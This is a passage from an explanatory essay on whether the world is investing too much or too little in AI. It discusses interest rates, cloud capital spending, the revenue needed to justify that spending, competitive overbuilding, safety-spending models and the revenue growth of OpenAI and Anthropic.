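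Real interest rate ≈ impatience + (η × growth) + yearly risk of extinction

Impatience is the rate at which people discount the future just because it is later, and η measures how quickly people value extra income less as they get richer. If impatience is 1% and η is 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%. Chow and colleagues use growth of 30% to define transformative AI that goes well, and that growth gives a real rate of 31%.

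They prefer interest rates to share prices because AI could push share prices up or down. Faster growth would raise future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today. Investors who feared extinction would also pay less for shares.

In the blog post that grew into the paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They argued that either transformative AI was probably a long way off or the market was making a very large mistake. Only the second possibility supports the view that too little is invested in AI.

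A low rate rules out less than one might expect, though. Suppose investors see some chance that growth will stay at 2% for ten years and then jump to 30% for the next ten, and otherwise expect it to stay at 2%. The same simple theory gives these rates on a 20-year bond:

| Chance of the jump to 30% growth | Real yearly rate on a 20-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.5% |
| 25% | 4.3% |
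| 50% | 6.2% |
| 100% | 17.0% |

The rate rises slowly at first because a bond is worth most to its owner if the boom doesn't happen, so that scenario has the most influence on the bond's price. Even if investors saw a one-in-ten chance of the largest economic change in history, the rate would rise by only half a percentage point.

### What rates show in 2026

American real rates have risen. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, report that many estimates of the natural rate have gone up by about one percentage point since 2020. The natural rate is the short-term real rate that would prevail after temporary disturbances pass. In the example above, a one-point rise would correspond to roughly a one-in-five chance of the boom.

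But the timing of the rise doesn't fit an AI explanation. Christensen and Rudebusch took four daily estimates of the natural rate, based on government bond prices up to the end of 2025, and added up their movements in the three days around each major AI release. If good news about AI were pushing rates up, the totals should have been positive, but they were all negative, between -0.23 and -0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch regard the rest as a puzzle.

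*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found the same pattern over longer periods. A July 2026 version examines 30 model releases by four companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Interest rates on long-term government bonds fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases during which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI earlier. The result remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of bonds tested when measured over three weeks on each side of a release, but not over six.

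So investors seem to respond to AI news, but in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues predicted. Taken literally, the simple theory implies that the average release lowered investors' forecasts of consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or made them think that an extreme outcome such as extinction was less likely. It would be strange if faster AI progress made investors expect less growth, so the simple theory probably leaves something out.

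One possible explanation is the way the gains are distributed. If AI makes the owners of technology shares rich and leaves everyone else worried about their wages, the worried majority will want to save more. If they save in government bonds, interest rates fall even as the economy booms. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the rate on safe loans drops to almost zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). Andrews and Farboodi mention two more explanations. Wealthy people may save most of what they gain from AI, and AI may improve the government's finances enough to make its bonds safer.

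Theory doesn't settle which way AI will move interest rates either. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presents an earlier model in which households competing to own wealth before AI arrives could push rates up well before any breakthrough. Central bankers also disagree. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has modestly raised his estimate of the natural interest rate because of higher productivity. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, expects AI to hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates.

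Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing, and that its effect on saving depends on what the growth consists of. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make today's goods more plentiful, but they might save as much as they can if they expect it to lead to an expensive treatment for ageing in 2040 that they would want to afford.

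Some evidence suggests that investors already expect a great deal from AI. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, work backwards from what companies are spending on AI to the growth that would justify it. They get expected long-term growth of about 7% a year, with a lot of risk. In their model this raises the safe interest rate by only half a percentage point, because risk makes people want safe assets. If they are right, rates can be low even when investors are very optimistic, and investors may not be underestimating AI. But their method assumes that the companies' spending is sensible, so it can't show whether that spending is too high or too low.

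Even a large rise in interest rates wouldn't show that the world should invest more in AI. Rates might rise because investors expected human extinction, and higher rates would make every data centre more expensive to finance. Interest rates at best measure what investors believe, and at present they don't measure it well.

### A shortage of computing power

Prices for computing equipment seem to offer more direct evidence of under-investment. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found that prices of memory chips and some other goods that data centres need had jumped by enough to raise overall American inflation. They expected further rises for a time, because demand was growing faster than factories could meet it. Buyers who pay such prices evidently think that another chip is worth more than it normally costs to make.

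That shows there are too few chips now. Whether a new factory or data centre is worth building depends on prices over its whole life. Suppose an AI chip costs $30,000, lasts four years, and earns its owner $20,000 after running costs in its first year, during a shortage. If new supply then cuts its earnings to $5,000 a year for the other three years, the chip earns $35,000 in total and was a good investment. If new supply cuts them to $3,000 a year, the chip earns $29,000 and its owner loses money. First-year earnings are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether the chip was a good investment.

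High prices on short-term contracts call for the same caution. A company that must have computing power next month may pay far more per hour than one that signs up for five years. If short-term prices are much higher than long-term ones, suppliers probably expect the shortage to end, since otherwise they would demand the high price on long contracts too. High prices on long contracts would be better evidence that the world is building too little computing capacity.

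Supply is already responding. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026. The computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips are more powerful. Growth like that could end a shortage quickly, although demand has also been growing fast.

While the shortage lasts, it also limits what more investment could achieve. If chip factories are running at full capacity, an AI company that spends another billion dollars on chips mostly takes them from other buyers and drives up the price. Relieving the shortage requires spending on new factories, which take about two years to build.

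## The case that too much is invested in AI

Many critics of the AI boom expect the companies building data centres to lose their investors' money. Others think even profitable spending can be too high, because AI companies compete for the same customers and other people bear the harm from accidents and misuse.

### Money spent and money promised

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect their combined capital expenditure to reach $720–740 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that they had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the year's total will be nearly three times that of 2024.

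Forecasters have struggled to keep up with the growth in capital spending. In October 2025, the market research firm TrendForce forecast that eight large cloud companies would spend $520 billion in 2026 (*CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026*, 2025). By May 2026, its forecast was $830 billion for nine companies (*North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx*, 2026). In October it raised that to $957 billion and forecast more than $1.5 trillion for 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). Another research firm, Dell'Oro, counts spending on data centres worldwide and expects more than $1 trillion in 2026 (IEEE ComSoc, *Dell’Oro*, 2026).

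| Estimate | Who counts | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company guidance | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | $720–740bn | Higher, but no total given |
| Wachter and Wachter | The same four and Oracle | $755bn | $1,090bn |
| TrendForce | The same five, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | $957bn | Over $1.5tn |
| Dell'Oro | Data centres worldwide | Over $1tn | – |

Part of the increase comes from higher equipment prices. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) gives TrendForce's estimate that memory chips will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027, because the companies are buying more chips and paying much more for each. If those shares apply to the October totals, spending on everything except memory stays at about $500 billion in both years. Some suppliers also demand payment in advance, according to 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元*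 (2026), which moves spending earlier without adding equipment. A 60% rise in capex in 2027 could therefore buy much less than 60% more computing power, but the companies would still have to earn back the full amount.

Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, but only $70 billion of that falls due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Even that $70 billion is slightly more than the company's annualised revenue. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion in leases that hadn't started and other obligations.

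AI companies' commitments to rent computing power often pay for cloud companies' capex. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on its contracts to supply computing power to Anthropic and OpenAI. Adding Anthropic's $895 billion to the cloud companies' capex would count many data centres twice, once when Amazon builds them and again when Anthropic rents them. Capex figures also leave out some construction. Meta is paying only 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will lease from 2028 and 2029, and other investors are paying the rest.

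### What $2.5 trillion of equipment has to earn

Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' capital spending at about $2.5 trillion from 2024 to 2027. They assume that investors want a return of 15% a year and that the equipment loses 25% of its value each year, which corresponds to a useful life of about four years. On those assumptions, $100 of equipment has to bring in $40 a year after electricity and staff are paid for, with $25 to cover the lost value and $15 for investors. At that rate, $2.5 trillion of equipment has to bring in $1 trillion a year.

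But the companies will never own $2.5 trillion of working equipment from those four years, because the oldest machines will have lost more than half their value before the newest arrive. In the table, each year's purchases arrive at the end of the year.

| Year | Capex | Value left at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $226bn | $95bn |
| 2025 | $381bn | $214bn |
| 2026 | $755bn | $566bn |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090bn | $1,090bn |
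| **Total** | **$2,452bn** | **$1,966bn** |

Equipment worth $1,966 billion has to earn about $790 billion a year. Some of that equipment is unrelated to AI, since the five companies already spent $155 billion in 2022, on warehouses and offices as well as data centres. If they would have kept spending that much each year without the AI boom, the extra equipment has to earn about $620 billion a year.

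Nobody knows how long an AI chip will stay useful, or what return would compensate investors for the risk. Wachter and Wachter take their 15% return from the asset manager Vanguard, which gives a range of 10–25%. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, which implies yearly depreciation of about 17%, while Epoch AI uses 30% in its GATE model. The next table applies these figures to the whole $2,452 billion.

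| Yearly loss of value | 10% return | 15% return | 25% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | $560bn | $670bn | $880bn |
| 25% | $690bn | $790bn | $980bn |
| 30% | $750bn | $850bn | $1,040bn |

In *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, Martens (2024) estimated that if the cost of training AI models kept rising as fast as it had been, productivity in advanced economies would have to grow by 3% a year to sustain the increase until 2030. At the top of Aghion and Bunel's range, AI would add 1.24 percentage points a year, enough to reach 3% only where productivity was already growing by almost 1.8%. Martens thought the world's AI hardware might cost more than $1 trillion by the mid-2030s. The big cloud companies will probably spend more than that in 2027 alone, so the productivity growth needed to sustain the investment has risen much sooner than he expected.

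### The productivity boom that managers must expect

The first step in Wachter and Wachter's inference from spending to growth is to work out how much more productive AI must have become to justify the $2.5 trillion. They start with the equipment that the five companies owned before the boom. If $155 billion a year was just enough to replace the quarter that wore out, the companies owned $620 billion of it. Suppose that AI then becomes B times as productive, so that the companies want B times as much equipment. In the simplest version of the model, they buy all of it in the first year, along with replacements for what has worn out. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. Their total spending is then:

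$2,452bn = $620bn × [0.25 + (B − 1) + 0.75 × B]

This gives B ≈ 2.7. The 15% return doesn't appear in the equation because Wachter and Wachter assume that investors want the same return before and after the boom. If investors now want a higher return, AI has to be even more productive to justify the spending.

The 2.7 figure reflects what managers believe, and they could all be wrong. Each company may also be building for a larger share of the market than it can get. Wachter and Wachter tested this by assuming that every company expects to be the only survivor. Amazon's spending would still imply that AI had become 2.0 times as productive, and Oracle's 6.1 times. Wachter and Wachter also allow that cautious managers may be investing less than the technology justifies.

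Investment could fall sharply even if AI produces real economic gains. In the scenario with no further breakthrough, AI adds about 5% to GDP by 2030 and the companies' capital spending settles at $441 billion a year, well under half the estimate for 2027. Once the companies have enough equipment, they only need to replace what wears out. So a collapse in chip orders in the early 2030s wouldn't by itself show that the earlier spending was a mistake.

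Wachter and Wachter conclude that the boom has appeared in investment figures but not yet in productivity figures. If a productivity boom never comes, they write, the build-out will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history", but they don't think anyone should be certain of that outcome.

### Cloud revenue, cash flow and the reply from demand

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, took in $46 billion, Microsoft's Azure about $33 billion and Google Cloud about $31 billion, according to 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Together, that is an annual rate of about $440 billion, 56% higher than a year earlier. Much of this revenue comes from ordinary storage and database work, and the companies have to cover electricity and staff before they can use it to pay for equipment.

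So all of this revenue, AI-related or not, is far below the $790 billion a year that the equipment will have to earn at the end of 2027. But the $790 billion includes chips that nobody has bought yet and equipment that Meta uses to sell advertising. For the end of 2026, the same calculation gives about $470 billion. If each of the three cloud businesses keeps growing at its current rate, their combined revenue will reach about $700 billion a year in late 2027 and $1.15 trillion a year after that.

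The companies look better when their added revenue is compared with the capex that preceded it. The three businesses added about $157 billion of annualised revenue in a year. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft had spent about $290 billion on capex in 2025, so each dollar of capex was followed by about 55 cents of extra yearly revenue. If equipment has to earn 40 cents per dollar after running costs, that leaves 15 cents to cover those costs, which is tight but not absurd. The comparison is crude because some of the capex paid for warehouses or replaced old machines, and part of Google Cloud's growth came from selling chips outright.

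The growth also has to last. Tunguz, a venture investor, calculates that going from roughly $150 billion of revenue today to $1.35 trillion in five years would take growth of 55% a year. The three cloud businesses together are growing at about that rate now, but five years of it would make them nine times as large.

The companies are running short of spare cash. Free cash flow is the money a business's operations bring in minus its capex. By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. The credit-rating agency S&P expects six large companies, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029.

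Good investments can produce negative cash flow. Suppose every dollar of equipment brings in 50 cents a year for the next four years, or twice what it cost. A company that spends $1 billion, $2 billion, $4 billion and $8 billion in successive years will have cash flows of −$1 billion, −$1.5 billion, −$2.5 billion and −$4.5 billion. Its cash flow gets worse every year even though every purchase is profitable. A company making terrible purchases could report the same figures for a while, so cash flow is better evidence of how much the companies depend on lenders than of whether the equipment will pay for itself.

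The companies reply that they can't supply all the computing power customers want. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October. Microsoft's business customers have signed contracts for $677 billion of future purchases, 73% more than a year earlier. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

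Signed contracts are stronger evidence than forecasts, but their value depends on whether the customers can pay. AI companies that still lose money are among the largest buyers of computing power, and they pay for some of it with their investors' money. If those investors lost confidence, the cloud companies could lose customers and access to cheap loans at the same time.

In *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) says he thinks AI companies are already finding it harder to borrow. As evidence, he cites the price of insurance against default by several of them, which has risen sharply since the summer, above all for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. He expects cheaper Chinese models to hold down profits and local opposition to stop many data centres. He would welcome a slowdown, because it might let the bubble deflate instead of bursting.

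His evidence from the loan market is the strongest part of this argument. The threat from cheap models is less evident so far, since Carollo and colleagues found that few American customers use open-source ones. A bust could also spread beyond the technology companies, because outside investors now provide more of the money. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) argues in *Data Centers* that the way companies finance the build-out increases borrowing and makes the risks harder to see.

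### When investors lose and society gains

Investors can lose money on things that turn out to be very useful. Krugman's example is the information-technology boom of the late 1990s, which changed the world and bankrupted many of its leading firms. During that boom, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed.

Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to lay a network, finds too few customers and goes bankrupt. A rival buys the cables for $1 billion and can make a profit at prices too low for the first owner to repay its debt. The lenders have lost $9 billion. But if the network gives its users more than $10 billion of value over its life, after running costs, society has still gained.

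Wachter and Wachter consider American railways the closest precedent for the AI build-out. The network grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890 and 254,000 in 1916, then shrank to about 93,000 by 2020. Most of the abandonment came decades after the boom, when cars and motorways replaced trains. GDP per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910, though railways were only one cause. The precedent shows that a country can grow rich while building more of something than it will eventually want, but these figures don't show what railway investors earned.

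The AI build-out may be larger relative to the economy than either the railway or the telecommunications boom. Columbia Business School reports Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that investment in AI infrastructure could average 2.8% of GDP, more than railway investment at its peak. Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' capital spending at 2.4% of American GDP in 2026, compared with about 1.5% at the height of the telecommunications boom. Their figure is higher than Epoch AI's 1.4% for early 2026 partly because it includes what the companies spend abroad.

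AI equipment also wears out much sooner than fibre. If customers for a fibre network arrive five years late, nearly all of the cable is still usable. Servers and networking equipment make up about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure, and data centres the other 35%. If the equipment lost a quarter of its value each year and the data centres lasted 25 years, $100 spent in that proportion would be worth about $43 after five years. About $15 of that would be equipment, and $28 would be data centres that needed new chips. So if demand for AI arrives late, society will probably salvage less from this boom than it did from the fibre boom.

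### Why profitable spending can still be too high

Companies can overspend even when each makes a sensible decision. Suppose two AI companies each earn $50 billion a year, and either could spend $20 billion on a better model and take $30 billion of profit from its rival. If only one does so, it ends up with $60 billion and the other with $20 billion. If both do, neither gains from the other and each ends up with $30 billion. Whatever its rival does, a company earns $10 billion more by spending the money, so both spend it.

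Together the companies have spent $40 billion to keep the positions they already had. Society still gains if the better models are worth an extra $60 billion to customers, but it loses $30 billion if they are worth only an extra $10 billion. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that companies racing for a winner-take-all prize can together invest more than is best for society, since each invests as if it might win. Wachter and Wachter see the same pattern in the current AI build-out, where five companies are building at once for overlapping groups of customers.

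Companies can also overspend on AI because outsiders bear some of the harm it causes. Suppose that releasing a powerful model would bring its maker $10 billion in profit and its users another $20 billion in benefits, but would carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe costing the world $50 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the release makes the world $20 billion worse off on average. But the company's shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. If it is worth $1 trillion, their expected loss is $1 billion, so the release makes them $9 billion better off on average.

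This argument is much stronger for some AI spending than for the rest. A company that trains a model able to design a virus creates a danger that a company running a customer-service chatbot doesn't. Cutting total spending would reduce the risk only if it cut the dangerous part. But chips are easy to move between uses, so a larger supply makes dangerous models cheaper to train.

If a pause can make AI's benefits safer to obtain, spending that speeds up AI can be too high now even if the same spending would be justified later. The Stanford economist Charles Jones found in one paper that people might reasonably accept fairly large risks from AI if it also helped them live longer. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, which summarises and extends that paper, adds the option of pausing to work on safety, and this weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

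### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) also tried to calculate how much it is worth spending to make AI less likely to kill everyone. The paper begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. The calculation counts only people alive today.

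How much to spend then depends on how much of the risk money can remove. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time, and safety work can eliminate at most half of that. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the part that can be removed. If x is total spending, measured in years of GDP:

Risk of extinction = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5ˣ

In the March 2025 version of the paper, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, and was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

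These results look far too high for the inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, while lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The model appears to measure spending in decades of income and the value of a life in years of income, which overvalues each life tenfold. When both are measured in years, the best amount of spending in the main example falls to zero, because even the first dollar yields only about 40 cents of benefit.

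With the units corrected, the model still supports a large safety budget if the risk of extinction is higher. At a 5% risk, it gives 8.3% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. A smaller risk could also justify a lot of spending if the first few billion dollars achieved much more than the model assumes. That is plausible in a field with few researchers, but nobody has measured it.

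Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without any appeal to the distant future, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general. More precise claims about AI deserve less trust. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, uses Jones's results to argue that safety work has less than a thousandth of the money it should have, but this estimate depends on the same faulty units.

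### Too much in total, too little in parts

The world could be spending too much on AI overall and too little on some of the things that make it useful or safe. The figures in this table are invented.

| Yearly spending | Best for society | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and chips | $600bn | $750bn |
| Training staff and reorganising firms | $200bn | $100bn |
| Safety research | $20bn | $1bn |
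| **Total** | **$820bn** | **$851bn** |

Here the total is $31 billion too high, but moving money between the rows would help far more than changing the total. Cutting every row by 4% would bring the total close to the right level, while leaving firms even less for reorganisation and researchers even less for safety.

The best amount to spend on one kind of investment also depends on how much is spent on the others. If firms spent more on reorganising their work, they would find more uses for AI, and data centres that now look excessive might pay for themselves. Some apparent overbuilding could therefore be a shortage of complementary investment. Safety research could have a similar effect, since hospitals and banks would buy more AI if they had better reasons to trust it.

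Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. A 2% tax on the capital spending that TrendForce expects from nine cloud companies in 2026 would raise about $19 billion, if it didn't change what they bought. The tax would slightly discourage the race to build and would pay for safety research that the companies have too little reason to do themselves. But it would make computing power more expensive for firms that are still learning how to use it.

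## What AI companies' revenue shows about speed

AI companies' revenue is the most up-to-date evidence on whether AI's abilities are turning into economic value, but it isn't clear how much we can conclude from it. In *An update on AI’s most important number*, Epoch AI researchers You and Bye (2026) treat each quarter of rapid revenue growth as important evidence about AI's path. Customers now pay almost $10 billion a month to use Claude and GPT models, which helps fund the computing power for better ones. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found that AI developers account for a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's output, but that AI's effect on productivity across the economy still looks small. They expect large effects eventually.

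AI companies' revenue could be an early sign of gains that will later reach most firms, or it could come mainly from a few heavy users. Businesses bought computers for years before productivity growth picked up, which is a reason not to assume the first.

### From $2 billion to more than $100 billion

OpenAI took in about $28 million in 2022, a year that included ChatGPT's first month. By August 2023 its annualised revenue was $1 billion, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. Anthropic's was $100 million that October. You and Bye give these totals for the two companies together:

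| Date | Combined annualised revenue | Growth since the previous row, at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1bn | – |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5bn | 3.1 times |
| Start of 2026 | $30bn | 4.7 times |
| August 2026 | $105bn | 7.5 times |

The totals are approximate. Todd has the companies reaching $100 billion by July, while Axios (2026) reported an estimate of about $120 billion late that month.

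You and Bye write that technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely double it in a year, and that mature technology giants grow by 20–30% a year. OpenAI and Anthropic went from $1 billion to $100 billion in about three years. That growth would have taken more than six and a half years at a doubling every year, and about 21 years at 25% a year. The comparison makes AI's growth look slightly more unusual than it is, because two companies make most of the sales. Many manufacturers shared the market for personal computers, so no single company's revenue showed how fast the whole market was growing.

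### Three correct figures for one company

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before listing its shares. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%. Four quarters of growth at 47% would still multiply revenue by 4.6, roughly the same as the growth in the two companies' combined revenue in 2025.

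OpenAI's revenue growth sped up as Anthropic's slowed. OpenAI's revenue rose by 18% in the second quarter and almost 50% in the third, when it reached $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). OpenAI's first-quarter revenue in the next table is calculated from these figures.

| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
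| OpenAI | $5.7bn | $6.7bn | $10.0bn |
| Combined | $10.4bn | $18.3bn | $27.0bn |
| Combined, multiplied by four | $42bn | $73bn | $108bn |

Multiplying a quarter's revenue by four gives its average annualised rate, which a steadily growing company reaches about halfway through the quarter. The $108 billion is therefore the rate for mid-August, and it fits well with You and Bye's $105 billion for the start of that month.

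Anthropic is growing so fast that its annual revenue figure depends heavily on the period used. Its revenue was about $35 billion in the twelve months to September, while its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the filing, estimates annualised revenue of $80 billion at the end of October. This estimate also suggests a sharper slowdown than the accounts show, because annualised revenue was $65 billion at the end of July and so grew by only 23% in the next three months.

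Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, mainly because demand exceeded the computing capacity it had booked. The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, as Deutscher (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, so it had to pay a premium for more at short notice. A $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations was also enough by itself to turn a profit into a loss.

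AI companies' losses don't seem to come from selling access to their models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts Anthropic's cost of running its models for customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.3 billion. Developing the next models costs far more. OpenAI is in a weaker position, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion.

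Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from a small group of customers. About 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and they supplied 74% of revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, about $230 each. Sacra also reports net revenue retention of roughly 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Since total revenue had grown about twelvefold, roughly three quarters of it came from customers who were already buying then. So the growth mostly reflects heavier use by firms that already had the tools, and is weaker evidence of how quickly AI is reaching everyone else.

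### How coding agents came to earn billions

Programming is the one occupation in which we can follow AI from a test to a large business.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2021 | OpenAI introduces Codex, a model for writing code |
| Mid-2024 | Agents can produce some repairs that pass SWE-bench's automatic tests |
| February 2025 | Anthropic launches Claude Code |
| April–May 2025 | OpenAI launches its own coding agents under the Codex name |
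| Around the end of 2025 | Claude Code reaches $1 billion of annualised revenue |
| February 2026 | Claude Code passes $2.5 billion |

The launch dates are from Sacra, and the revenue figures are from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, which counts from Claude Code's wider release in mid-2025. It took about a year and a half to get from agents that could pass some of the tests to a product earning $1 billion a year.

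Those agents were far from reliable, as METR's review of their repairs showed. But a programmer can throw away a bad repair before it does any harm, so imperfect AI can earn a lot wherever somebody can easily check its work. A passenger in a self-driving car can't undo a bad turn, and Yudkowsky thought such a car would be almost worthless if it were only nearly reliable.

Reliability still seems to have mattered. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a critical threshold around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $9 billion at the end of that year, and Fortune (2026) put it at $47 billion in May 2026. ChatGPT had a similar effect on OpenAI, whose revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and about threefold the next year.

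Coding's share of Anthropic's jump in revenue is less certain. Claude Code's $2.5 billion was a modest part of the company's revenue, but other firms also pay to use Claude in their own coding products. Sacra splits revenue into usage fees (79%) and subscriptions, but not by occupation. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest catalyst of growth, which is consistent with the timing.

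Other occupations lack some of programming's advantages. Code sits in files that an agent can read and change, and a test can often reveal a mistake within minutes. AI developers can also use such tests to train the next model. An insurer, by contrast, may not learn for years whether it priced a policy correctly. Sacra notes that selling to professions such as law and finance requires reliable output and connections to specialised systems. Some projects outside programming still look promising. For example, the consulting firm PwC reports cutting one insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days.

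AI companies also risk competing with their own customers. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software to lawyers, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product. The switch didn't reduce how much lawyers spent on AI, but it gives a company that sells models to many industries a reason to be careful about entering those industries itself.

If programming's main advantage is that its output can be checked quickly, bookkeeping should follow sooner than legal advice, because accounts have to balance. A long delay even in bookkeeping would suggest that programming is an exception and its revenue is a poor guide to other work.

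### Value that produces no revenue

AI is worth much more to consumers than they pay for it. The survey-based estimate put American users' surplus at $183 billion a year in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $100 billion a year from all their customers worldwide. Even half the estimate would be close to the two companies' combined revenue.

Falling prices widen this gap. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI is falling thirteenfold a year. At that rate, a firm using 20 times as much AI of the same quality as a year ago would pay only 54% more. If it used ten times as much, it would pay 23% less, and its supplier's revenue from it would fall.

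Customers spend much of what they save from lower prices on better models. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 costs five times as much per token (a short piece of text) as its Sonnet 5.5. Lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by only about $600 million between the second and third quarters, less than 4% of the third-quarter total.

Some models earn little because users can download them. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Yet in tests of cyber abilities, the best downloadable model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only six or seven months behind the best closed ones. People who run such a model on their own computers may get nearly the same benefit without paying its developer. Google's AI is also hard to see in revenue figures because the company builds it into Search and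 other products it already sells or supports with advertising.

As Christiano pointed out, AI companies' own use of AI brings in no revenue either. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching biological data and helped identify an enzyme system. The agents used 210 million tokens, for which an outside customer would have paid only $10,500 even at $50 per million, the top price Sacra lists. Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does, so the discovery could be worth far more than that or nothing.

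Internal use matters most for the takeoff debate. If AI began to do most of the research for a company's next model, the company might spend less on research or get more research for the same money. Revenue would rise only later, when customers bought the result. Someone watching sales could therefore miss the start of the process that Yudkowsky expects to be decisive.

### Double counting and investors' money

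Companies also count sales differently. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales (Mills 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). In September, news outlets put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion because the company had recalculated it using Anthropic's method. The figure under OpenAI's usual method was $50 billion.

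The adjustment in the other direction is much smaller. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* cites a Reuters calculation that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million for cloud sales in 2025. That was less than 8% of its revenue that year. The table assumes that cloud partners still take the same share. It uses OpenAI's figure for the end of September and Sacra's estimate for Anthropic a month later.

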